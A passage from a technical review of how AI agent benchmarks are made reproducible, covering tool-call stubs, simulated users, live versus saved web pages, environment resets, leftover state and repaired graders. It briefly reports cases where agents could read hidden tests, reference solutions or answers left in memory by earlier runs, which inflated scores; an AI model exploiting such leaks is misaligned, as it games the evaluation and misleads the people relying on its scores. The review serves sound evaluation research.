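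Lu and colleagues chose to return errors rather than invent replies, and they acknowledge that an agent on a valid but unrecorded path gets an error. They argue that the risk is limited because about 24% of the calls in successful runs departed from the recorded solution, while 66.8% of the calls in failed runs were major departures. The first figure shows that other routes can succeed. The second is ambiguous because a foolish call and a sensible but unrecorded one both count as major departures, and the error reply may itself have caused the failure. They also avoided the cancelled-booking problem by keeping only tools that need no login and have no memory between calls, which left 240 of about 3,000 servers.

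In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026), the stub gives an uninformative reply to any call that doesn't match the reference solution. A score from such a stub partly measures how closely the agent's plan resembles that solution.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests travel planning, has a more forgiving design. When a call matches no recording, perhaps because a place name differs slightly, a model writes a reply based on the eight most similar recordings. The software logs these replies separately, so the main set of recordings contains only real replies. Maintainers can later send the missed calls to the real service and publish a larger set, which should have a new version number.

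### StableToolBench and web services that stopped working

ToolBench, released in 2023, tested models on a large collection of real web services. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated four of ToolBench's published tests months later and got lower scores on all of them. Only 44.4% of the calls they tried still worked. When they deliberately disabled some of the working tools, scores fell considerably.

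StableToolBench looks for a recorded reply to each tool call, then tries the real service, and asks GPT-4 Turbo to write a reply if both fail. With this system in place, disabling half the tools changed scores by no more than normal variation. Guo and colleagues also replaced the grading model and kept only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that their judges considered solvable. StableToolBench is therefore a different test from ToolBench, and pooling their scores would be a mistake.

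The recordings matched about 97% of calls from agents whose earlier runs had contributed to them, but only 76% to 91% of calls from newer agents. Coverage also depended heavily on a small share of the recordings. With 91.6% of the final set, the match rate for the older agents was only about 36%. The system saves new replies as people use it, so two agents tested a month apart may face quite different stubs unless the evaluator freezes the recordings.

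The model behind the generated replies matters too. Guo and colleagues tried two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at two temperatures, and one agent's score ranged from 73.2% to 77.3%, which they considered normal variation. That much variation is acceptable in a broad comparison, but 4 points could easily change the ranking of two close agents. They also warned that the company hosting the model could change it. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) later trained a model to imitate more than 7,000 services. Maintainers can store this model and keep it unchanged.

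People shown real and simulated replies from 70 services had trouble telling them apart. But the simulated replies may be false, and Guo and colleagues say a reasonable invented temperature is good enough for a question about today's weather. Invented replies work for testing whether an agent calls the right tool, but not whether it finds the right fact.

### UniACE: seven benchmarks under one tool interface

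*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks to one harness with a common format for tool calls, keeping the tasks and success criteria the same. The benchmarks cover 24 domains, including databases, shopping, customer service and web search: AgentBench, BFCL, τ-bench, its successor τ²-bench, BrowseComp, MultiAgentBench and Agent-SafetyBench. The experiment took more than 400,000 runs with 15 models, and each run had its own copy of the environment.

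On the six benchmarks that measure task completion, Zhu and colleagues compared two models per benchmark with their published scores. Of the 46 resulting pairs of model and domain, 24 scored higher under UniACE and 22 scored lower. Some of the changes were very large:

| Domain | Model | Published | UniACE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench Database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% | +26.6 |
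| AgentBench Web Shopping | Llama-2-70B | 5.6% | 54.9% | +49.3 |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% | −32.5 |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% | +35.7 |
| τ²-bench Retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% | −35.5 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 69.3% | +20.4 |

On τ-bench Retail, GPT-4o went from 41 points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo to 27 points behind. Chance can't plausibly explain a reversal of that size on 115 tasks. After reading the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo more often wrote short calls that worked immediately, while GPT-4o's longer output delayed calls or broke the format. That may partly explain the reversal, but a general problem with GPT-4o's tool calls should also have hurt it on the airline tasks, where it stayed ahead, 44% to 38%, under the same harness.

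The explanation for GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain on the database tasks is more convincing. AgentBench originally required the model to write each action as text in a set format, and many attempts failed because the software couldn't read the model's output. Structured tool calls prevented many of these failures.

The UniACE runs differ from the published ones in several ways, including the system prompt, the memory format, the tool-call format and the rules for retrying and stopping. For example, τ-bench allowed 30 actions, while UniACE allowed 20 steps. The published scores also come from earlier runs by other people, and some of the hosted models may have changed since. The results are strong evidence that scores from the two set-ups aren't comparable, but they can't show how much of any change came from the tool interface or that the UniACE score is the correct one.

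A common interface also changed safety scores. On Agent-SafetyBench, Llama-3.1-70B acted safely in 31.2% of interactions under the original set-up but in only 21.0% under UniACE. Qwen2.5-72B's safety score dropped even further, by 14.4 points to 22.9%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more of the models' actions went through under UniACE, including unsafe ones that formatting errors had previously blocked. If so, an awkward tool interface can make an agent look safer than it is.

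### The same agents on the live web and on saved pages

Zhu and colleagues also ran two web research tests both online and offline under the UniACE harness. Agents used the live web in the online runs, while in the offline runs they used snapshots of the benchmark's reference sources, which people had checked by hand.

| Test | Model | Published | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5% | 24.5% | 59.0% |
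| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 84.1% | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four scores were higher offline, but by anywhere from 7 to almost 38 points, so no single correction could convert online scores into offline ones. GPT-4o-mini led Llama-3.1-70B by 4 points online and 35 offline.

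Individual runs show how conditions on the live web can change an agent's answer. In one task, the agent had to name the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. Using a saved Forbes page, it gave the reference answer, Zhang Yiming. Online, it answered Zhong Shanshan because of a search result with an outdated ranking. In another version of the online run, the search tool returned no text excerpts, so the agent had to open the pages. Forbes repeatedly blocked access, and at the step limit the agent gave a third name from the only full article it had opened.

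The offline runs kept the web from changing, but they also had the agents search a small collection that people had built around the answers, with cleaner text than live pages. One saved record had 176 characters, while a live page from the same task had about 13,000, many of them from menus and other clutter. Qwen3-30B-A3B read an average of 127,000 tokens per task online and 17,000 offline. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues say that the gaps aren't estimates of how much the web's instability reduces an agent's performance.

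A snapshot can also make a result repeatable while hiding an ambiguity in the question. One task depended on the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones. The reference answer was based on Rochester, New York, but live search results favored his birthplace, Endicott. The offline agent used Rochester and passed, while the online agent looked for the mayor of Endicott and failed.

### Changing only the simulated user

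Several experiments have kept the agent, tools and tasks the same and changed only the model that plays the customer. Jain and Sandhu's airline result, a range of 64% to 92%, comes from a larger test of GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks in four domains, with seven customer models. Depending on the customer model, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% overall and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the 114 retail tasks. Even with one run per task, gaps this large are unlikely to be mostly chance.

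The score can also stay the same while the test changes. The simulated customer's most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the pass rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call. On the telecom tasks, the agent scored 94.7% whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. According to a model-based check, Sonnet followed all of its instructions in 47.4% of those runs and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%.

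A different customer model can also reorder the agents. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, tested four models on τ²-bench with three versions of Claude Sonnet as the customer, with four runs per task. These are two of the models on the retail tasks:

| Simulated customer | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8% | 73.7% |
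| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7% | 75.7% |

INTELLECT-3 was 11 points ahead with the oldest customer model and 5 behind with the newest. The leader on the airline tasks changed too, but the order on the telecom tasks didn't. *Rufus-Air* took other models' published scores from reports, two of which don't name their customer model, so readers can't tell whether those scores are comparable.

The customer model may also favor agents from its own developer. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people's emotions, used two simulated users from different developers, and each gave a higher score to its own developer's model. Without those two models, the two simulated users' rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.93). An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a customer model from a company that has no agent in the comparison.

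None of this shows which simulated user is most like a person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on 18 retail tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent. The tasks were chosen so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50%. With participants from the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the differences were larger on some groups of tasks. On tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

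Part of that mismatch comes from how the study sorted the tasks. It based each task's difficulty level on five simulated runs, and an agent can fail all five by chance. If its true success rate on a task is 30%, that happens about one time in six. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so one simulated customer can't represent both groups.

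A simulator that produces more realistic conversation also may not rank agents more accurately. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared six simulators with 351 real sessions. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall score, but SimulatorArena's ranking of nine agents agreed better with real users' satisfaction. The rank correlation was 0.67 for SimulatorArena and 0.44 for the Claude Sonnet 5 simulator. If there were no ties, they put 30 and 26 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the right order, respectively, which is a modest difference with only nine agents.

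### WAREX: adding faults on purpose

Unlike real websites, stubs usually work perfectly. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between the agent and the website to delay pages or replace them with errors. They tested GPT-4o on three benchmarks, each with its own harness. When they ran the program without adding faults, it didn't lower the success rate.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
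|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, agents often gave up after a fault, taking about 3 steps instead of 12.6. Telling agents to refresh the page restored nearly all the lost performance on WebVoyager but did little on REAL, where the change under network errors was one task out of 112. The harness also affected how well agents tolerated slow pages. Delays of more than 5 seconds hurt agents that used one browser-control program, while agents that used another tolerated delays of up to about 30 seconds.

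The measured value of the instruction to refresh depends on the environment. On a copy of WebVoyager where every page loads, the instruction would have almost nothing to fix. An evaluator might conclude that it was useless, but that conclusion would not hold for a website that sometimes fails.

The drops in performance show that a fault-free test can miss a serious weakness. They aren't an estimate of how much performance an agent loses on the ordinary web, because Kara and colleagues chose how often the faults occurred. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current agents may recover much better.

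### Live services or snapshots

The case for live services is that agents will have to work with them. Kara and colleagues argue that controlled benchmarks give a false sense of reliability because they leave out slow connections, broken pages and redesigned sites. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) also argues for using real tools, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It considers MCP stable enough for a benchmark. MCP can keep the form of a call stable, but not the data behind the tool. Lu and colleagues made their recordings because MCP servers change their replies, go offline and limit repeated calls.

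The usual objection to live services is that scores from different dates aren't comparable. This problem also affected the first OSWorld, where some tasks depended on live websites. Evaluators can avoid it by testing all the agents during the same period. *Rufus-Air* ran its web search tests this way in April 2026, with the same search service, region and language for every model, and treats the results as comparable only within that period. If the agents also take turns task by task, a news site that closes halfway through a week of testing affects about half of each agent's runs.

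Running agents side by side doesn't make their conditions identical. A website might block an agent that opens pages too quickly, which is a fair result if the same would happen in normal use. But if both agents share an IP address, the fast one can get the slow one blocked too. Reference answers, such as the name of a school's current headmaster, also go out of date. The evaluator can't add next year's agent to the comparison without running the old agents again.

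A live test with alternating runs can show which agent did better on the real service during the test period, which is useful to a company choosing a product now. Snapshots and coded stubs suit comparisons over several years and most tests of interventions, because both sides of the comparison can get the same replies to the same calls. The results show how well an agent works with that particular body of evidence or simulated business. Stubs that use a model to generate replies can support claims about which tools and arguments an agent chooses, provided the model stays the same.

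An evaluator who uses recorded stubs should also report how often each agent's calls matched no recording, and try a sample of those calls on the real service. Suppose agent A leads agent B by 6 points, but 20% of B's calls matched no recording and most of the sampled ones were valid on the real service. A's lead may then come from gaps in the recordings, and the evaluator should add the missing replies and run both agents again.

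Evaluators can also give a fixed test some of the realism of a live service by recording the faults that a real service produces over a month, then replaying them at the same points for every agent. The fault schedule becomes part of the scenario and gets a version number like the other parts. Replaying faults can't reproduce one that nobody has seen, so a small live test is still useful before deployment.

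## Evidence on resets and on state left by earlier runs

Fixed data and reliable stubs keep a test the same only if every run starts from them. An agent changes its environment as it works, and anything the reset doesn't undo becomes part of the next run's scenario. The task files stay the same, so checking their version number or hash won't detect the change.

### What can outlast a run

*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) divides the state of a software environment into databases and user files, which a system must save exactly; caches and search indexes, which it can rebuild; and temporary connections and displays, which it recreates at startup. The agent's memory and outside services can also retain state from earlier runs. In the refund scenario, any of these could affect the next run.

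| What survives | Possible effect on the next refund run | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and installed packages | A script from an earlier run saves several steps | A new container |
| Database rows | The booking is already cancelled | Restoring the database snapshot |
| Accounts and credentials | An old login opens a supervisor's tools | Revoking them at the service that issued them |
| Caches and search indexes | A search shows the booking's old status | Clearing them along with the database |
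| Background processes | A forgotten retry script sends another refund | Stopping the process |
| Agent memory | Old notes contain the booking number | An empty memory store for each run |
| Outside services | A refund request is still waiting in a queue | Cancelling it and confirming the cancellation |

Restoring a container from its image replaces its files and ends its processes, but doesn't affect a payment service or memory store that runs elsewhere. *BunshinRL* (2026) points out that restoring a local workspace can't undo effects outside it. Copying the original files back into a running container resets even less, because programs that are still running keep data in memory.

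*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes resets in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Under item T.4, evaluators should clear all old data and state before each new task. The paper gives the example of KernelBench, which tests models on writing code for graphics processors. KernelBench left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them even if evaluators had deleted all old files.

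The safest approach is a new machine for every run. *LegacyWorld* (2026) starts each run in a new Windows virtual machine and writes all changes to a temporary disk layer, which it discards afterwards. *SWE-Hub* (2026) uses a new container for each proposed code change, so that old build files and cached packages can't affect later checks. New machines take time to start, so some systems reuse them. *SWE-Hub* also keeps a pool of prepared containers that it cleans and reuses, and anything the cleaning misses remains for the next use.

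Another way to save money is to never carry out the agent's changes. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes a test of clinical agents that works this way because rebuilding the patient records would be costly. The agent gets a success message even for requests that a real server would refuse. The paper notes that a refused request leaves nothing to reset, so the test could report refusals at no extra cost.

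Reusing machines can also make it harder to measure an intervention's effect. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) compared a long, profession-specific system prompt with a one-sentence prompt on 60 bioinformatics problems, with three runs per problem for each prompt. The agent solved 46.7% with the long prompt and 56.7% with the short one. Each run started with an empty working directory but not necessarily a new cloud container, so software that one run installed outside that directory could have remained for the next.

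Leftover software could matter because the runs had tight time and token limits. With the long prompt, 88 of 180 runs hit a limit, against 61 with the short prompt. If runs with either prompt were equally likely to get a used container, leftover software would mostly add noise. If one prompt's runs usually came later, it could favor that prompt.

### Task order and parallel runs

Zhou and colleagues note that many WebArena tasks only read a website, so evaluators needn't reset it after every task. A read-only task leaves the site unchanged, but its result can still be invalid if an earlier task changed the site.

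For example, an agent might have to post a product review in one task and report the number of reviews in the next. If an agent does both correctly, its count is one higher than the answer key, so it fails the counting task. An agent that fails to post the review but counts correctly matches the answer key. Both agents score one out of two. If the counting task comes first, the better agent scores two and the other still scores one.

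Using the same task order for every agent doesn't solve this, because each agent's own actions affect the state in which its later tasks start. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) requires evaluators to reset WebArena's containers before testing each new agent. This keeps one agent's changes from affecting the next agent, but an agent's earlier tasks can still affect its later ones. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for running agent tests, therefore resets each session before another attempt can use it.

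Parallel runs can interfere with one another too, and small differences in timing can change which run comes first. *OSWorld 2.0* lets several runs share a website by putting a different user ID in each browser's cookie and keeping each user's data and uploads in a separate storage area, or *namespace*.

A reset can also go wrong if it happens while work is still in progress. In a stress test, Yan and colleagues switched a shared program from an old state to a new one without waiting for current requests to finish, and the two states mixed in all 100 trials. When the system blocked new requests and let current ones finish before switching, the states never mixed.

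A reset system is part of the configuration even when it works. Yan and colleagues compared their reset system with ordinary Docker containers, using four models on three benchmarks. Scores were higher under the new system in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 10 points. They conclude that it preserves performance, but the consistently higher scores suggest a small systematic difference, so evaluators shouldn't pool results from the two systems.

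Leftovers from an earlier attempt at the same task can have very large effects. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, gave five agents programming tasks both from a clean start and from the state left by another agent's failed attempt. The request, hidden tests, harness and limits were the same, and nobody told the agents that the earlier attempt had failed. These are the results on 90 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE:

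| Model | Clean start | After a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

GLM-5.3-Flash went from 18 points ahead of Qwen-3.8-Flash to 15 behind. The agents usually accepted the earlier work and missed its faults. In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

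These drops don't measure the effect of an ordinary failed reset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose work that an agent had submitted as finished but that failed the tests. Correct leftover work would probably raise scores instead.

### Outcome finality and separation between runs

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that evaluators often lump together as cleanup. *Outcome finality* means that no later event can change the result a score is meant to report. *Cross-unit separation* means that no run can change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome.

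In the refund scenario, the payment service might accept a request immediately but make the refund a minute later. A grader that checks before then finds no refund and fails the run. If the grader waits, it can score the final result, but the refund may still be visible to the next run. Giving each run its own payment account prevents that, but it doesn't correct a score taken too early.

Casheekar and Tangirala tested both conditions by replaying fixed tool calls without a model, so an agent's choices couldn't affect the results. A local service accepted each write immediately and applied it after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Each condition had 200 trials, 50 at each delay.

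A test of finality scored the same requested write in three ways. Scoring when the run ended gave 50 successes out of 200, because only the writes with no delay had finished. Waiting for every write to finish gave 200. Cancelling unfinished writes and confirming the cancellation gave 50 again, but the 150 failures were now final because those writes could no longer take effect. When writes finished before the tool call returned, the time of scoring made no difference.

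The separation test used pairs of runs. Run A requested a write, and run B then started by setting its own value in the service. Run B passed if its value was still there when the grader checked.

| Arrangement | Pairs in which A changed B's result |
|---|---|
| A and B share the service's state | 150 of 200 |
| A and B have separate namespaces | 0 of 200 |
| The evaluator waits for A's write, resets the service and checks it before B starts | 0 of 200 |
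| A requests no write | 0 of 200 |
| B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

When the runs shared state, each delayed write from run A arrived after run B had set its value and overwrote it. Without a delay, B's value overwrote A's. Even a reset that works perfectly may therefore not protect the next run if a request from an earlier run arrives after the reset.

The 150 affected pairs demonstrate this mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs in real benchmarks. The number depends on the delays chosen for the experiment. Three of the four were long enough to cause the problem in every pair, while the zero delay caused it in none.

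If evaluators can't separate two runs, Casheekar and Tangirala advise them to model the connection between the runs or count them as one unit. In the replay, counting them as one unit turned 400 runs into 200 pairs, but A still affected B in 150 of those pairs.

### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public papers and documentation of WebArena, WorkArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench, τ-bench, ToolSandbox, TheAgentCompany, RE-Bench, Cybench and AgentCanary.

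| What the documentation covers | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting state or deliberately keeping it | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling unfinished operations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for counting runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these benchmarks describe a reset, but none gives a complete rule for work still in progress when the agent stops. This doesn't affect τ-bench or ToolSandbox, because their tools finish each relevant change before they return. RE-Bench lets agents start long computations, but its documentation doesn't explain what happens to those still running when time runs out.

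Descriptions of resets also tend to omit evidence that the resets worked. *WorkArena* (2024), for example, has a function that removes whatever a task created, but Casheekar and Tangirala found no report of anyone checking that everything was gone. OSWorld returns its virtual machine to a snapshot, but its documentation doesn't cover services outside the machine.

Casheekar and Tangirala chose five of the ten benchmarks for their persistent services, long computations or system monitoring, so the counts don't represent agent benchmarks in general. One reviewer did all the coding. Private code may also include safeguards that the public documents omit.

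An evaluator who connects a well-documented benchmark to other software can still have problems with leftover state. τ-bench is one of the three benchmarks with explicit evidence for separate runs, but Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that its grader leaves the database in the wrong state. The grader resets the database and runs the reference solution in it to get the expected result, then never restores the agent's version.

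τ-bench's own software still gives correct scores, because it records the agent's final database first. Chen's separate scoring program read the database afterwards and found the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Replaying the saved tool calls on a clean database lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The error also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place at 98.0% to third at about 64%. Qwen3.7-Plus took first place with 73.1%, down from 97.7%, but its lead over the new second-placed model was within noise. The four models' scores fell by 24 to 34 points.

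### Why pass^k needs independent runs

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that connections between runs often distort pass^*k*, the reliability measure that Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. It is the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

For an agent with an 80% chance of success, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. To estimate it from *n* runs with *c* successes, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives

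estimated pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, all four runs succeeded in 70 of the 210 possible groups of four, so the estimate is 33%. The formula assumes that earlier runs leave outside state unchanged for later ones. It still produces a number when they don't, but that number no longer measures how reliably the agent works from a clean start.

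The table shows what could happen over four runs of the refund task if the agent has an 80% chance of success from a clean start.

| What carries over | Average success rate | Chance that all four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 41% |
| The payment log: after one successful refund, the service rejects all later ones | 25% | 0% |
| The database: after one successful refund, every later run passes automatically | 94% | 80% |
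| A cache shared by all four runs: half the time it raises success to 100%, otherwise it lowers it to 60% | 80% | 56% |

The payment log makes a fairly reliable agent look useless, while the database nearly doubles its apparent pass^4. The cache's effect is harder to notice because the average success rate is still correct. If the cache helps, all four runs succeed. If it hurts, the chance that all four succeed is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Averaging the two cases gives a pass^4 of 56%.

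*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that a condition shared by all *k* runs, such as the state of a cache, can raise pass^*k* above *p*ᵏ but can't push it below, provided the runs are otherwise independent. It recommends investigating large gaps between the two. But when one run affects the next, as with the payment log, pass^*k* can also fall below *p*ᵏ, so a pass^*k* that isn't above *p*ᵏ doesn't prove the runs are independent.

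A benchmark's pass^k (the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed) can be higher than its average success rate predicts even if no state carried over between runs, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of runs on 507 business tasks and had a pass^20 of 46.89%. If every run had an independent 58.31% chance of success, pass^20 would be only 0.002%. The agent is probably very reliable on about half the tasks and much less so on the rest. Evaluators looking for carryover should therefore compare runs of the same task, for instance those that shared a machine with those that didn't.

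### Field evidence

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) confirms that later runs in one of the institute's evaluations found and used material that an earlier run had left behind.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), which tests programming agents over several sessions, provides more evidence about isolating agents from hidden files than about state left by earlier runs. Singh discarded the first set of results after an audit showed that agents could reach the hidden tests and reference solutions. One memory system scored about 73% before the fix, 59% in a later table that has since been superseded, and 49.4% in the current results.

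Little of that drop can be credited to the fix with confidence, because the benchmark also grew from 22 to 60 task sequences and the 59% came from only one of the three planned repetitions. The leak also involved files that the agents should never have been able to reach, not work left by an earlier run. The case shows that results can be unstable while the boundaries around a test are changing, and that early scores shouldn't serve as a baseline.

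### When memory is part of the task

Some tests keep state on purpose. In DreamBench-SWE, earlier sessions contain a rule or fact that the agent needs in the third session. An agent with no memory between sessions passed 12% of the third sessions, compared with 49% for one with a full record of earlier events. Clearing memory after every session would remove the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

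Evaluators should then count each whole sequence as one unit. Under each condition, Singh ran 60 sequences three times, which gave 180 results, but the main statistical test treats the 60 sequences as the independent units. Each condition starts with an empty memory namespace, so one memory system can't use another's records.

Treating every session's result as independent can greatly overstate the evidence. For example, 20 sequences of ten scored tasks give 200 results. If results in the same sequence have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the overall average is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be for independent results. The 200 results then provide about as much information as 54 independent ones.

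Evaluators can also keep the agent's memory while resetting its environment. In *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), agents adapt as they work through three rounds of web tasks, and the evaluators restore the websites between rounds. Every agent gets the same task order, which makes the comparison fairer. But websites still change within a round, and the results might differ under another order. Running several orders would show how much the order affects the results.

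Even within a single long task, the reset policy can favor some agents over others. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that resetting the programming environment during long data analyses slightly improved results when performance had been low or medium but substantially worsened them when it had been high. The paper suggests that a reset clears accumulated errors from weak runs and useful intermediate results from strong ones. Such a test therefore needs a new version when its reset policy changes.

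### How to test a reset

A test with scripted actions can check a reset without the randomness of a model. For the refund scenario, it could work as follows:

1. Start two fresh environments and record the database, file hashes, installed packages, processes, accounts, payment queue and agent memory in each. Differences between the two, such as process numbers, show what to ignore.
2. Run a script that leaves a unique marker in each of these places. Include a background process and a refund request that both act one minute after the run ends.
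3. Carry out the normal reset and compare the environment with the fresh record, both immediately and after two minutes. No marker should be present either time.
4. Run a second script that completes the refund correctly. Its tool replies and grade should match those from a fresh environment. Repeat this with the scripts in the opposite order and in parallel.
5. Run a third script that does nothing. It should fail, and if it gets no verdict at all, the grader never ran.
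6. Switch off one part of the reset at a time and repeat the test. It should now find the marker that this part normally removes.

Structured records make it easier to compare state before and after a run. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone environment, can save its full state as a text file, so an evaluator can compare every recorded value. For outside services, Casheekar and Tangirala propose an *open-effects record*, which lists each operation that might still matter after the agent stops, its current status, and whether another run could encounter it. A refund, for example, stays in the record until the payment service confirms that it succeeded, failed or can no longer happen.

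Switching off parts of the reset matters because a check can miss the fault it is meant to find. Chen deliberately put faults into graders. In 57 cases, a separate test could tell the faulty grader from the normal one, and the checks caught 54 of these. The three misses all involved a grader that hid its own error, which led one check to report "not applicable" instead of a failure. Evaluators should therefore treat a check that couldn't run as unfinished.

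Comparing real agents' scores from early and late in an evaluation also helps, but it is much less sensitive than running fixed scripts. With 200 early and 200 late runs near a 50% success rate, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so a shift of less than about 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With fixed scripts, a single unexplained difference in a tool's reply is enough reason to stop and investigate.

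## Before-and-after evidence from repaired benchmarks

Maintainers who correct a faulty benchmark can estimate how much the faults mattered by comparing scores from before and after the repair. The comparison isolates the effect of the repair only if the same agent runs on both versions, or if the old and new graders score the same saved output. When only the grader has changed, regrading saved output is more precise, because two runs of an unchanged agent can differ by several points. If the newer score comes from a newer agent, the comparison can't separate the effect of the repair from improvement in the agent.

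### ELT-Bench: the same agents before and after

ELT-Bench tests agents on building data pipelines. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent loads data from several sources into a central database, then writes queries that turn the data into specified tables. The score is the share of 203 tables whose columns match the answer key. The original study got two tables right using Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the SWE-Agent harness. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026, *ELT-Bench-Verified*) used the same harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got 46 right. That still seemed low to them, so they audited the benchmark.

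Claude Opus 4.5 diagnosed 660 columns that didn't match the answer key, and a data engineer checked its reports. They attributed 218 of the mismatches, about a third, to the benchmark. In 156 of these, the grader had rejected a correct answer, such as a growth rate written as 0.0441 instead of 4.41. Another 30 columns had expected values that no reasonable query would produce. One of these columns was supposed to mark posts by the most influential user, but the key marked users with a reputation score of 995, who ranked 306th. The other 32 had ambiguous descriptions. Zanoli and colleagues left those unchanged because they think agents should be able to handle unclear requests.

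Zanoli and colleagues also considered correcting the 30 wrong columns. But when three engineers independently wrote queries for them, pairs of engineers agreed on an average of only 57.8% of the columns. The team therefore deleted the columns but kept all 203 tables. They scored SWE-Agent with each repair alone and with both together, and tested a second harness, ReAct, with the same model.

| Version of the benchmark | SWE-Agent | ReAct |
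|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 of 203 (22.7%) | 41 of 203 (20.2%) |
| Corrected grader only | 61 of 203 (30.0%) | – |
| Wrong columns removed only | 50 of 203 (24.6%) | – |
| Both repairs | 66 of 203 (32.5%) | 66 of 203 (32.5%) |

The paper gives the cost of only two full runs, one per agent, so the new scores apparently come from regrading saved output. If so, variation between runs can't explain the increase, most of which came from the grader.

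The repair also erased SWE-Agent's lead of five tables out of 203, which was not strong evidence that one harness was better. After the repair, both agents passed 66 tables, though not the same 66. The faults had lowered SWE-Agent's score by 20 tables and the other agent's by 25, so applying the same correction to every score would have been slightly wrong even for two agents that share a model.

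An audit like this one examines only failures, so it is biased toward raising scores and would miss wrong answers that the grader accepted. Zanoli and colleagues did have engineers judge a small sample of columns without seeing how the graders had scored them. The engineers accepted all 20 sampled columns that only the new grader had accepted, and all 15 that both graders had accepted. If 10% of the columns accepted by both graders were wrong, a sample of 15 would still include none of the wrong ones about one time in five. The engineers also accepted at least seven of 15 columns that both graders had rejected, so the corrected score may still be too low.

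Repairing a benchmark can raise or lower scores. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for contradictions between each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, they found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. One task asked for drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but its grader checked for drug names. Another named one data file in the instructions and used a different one in the reference solution. Tu and colleagues report that correcting the benchmark raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

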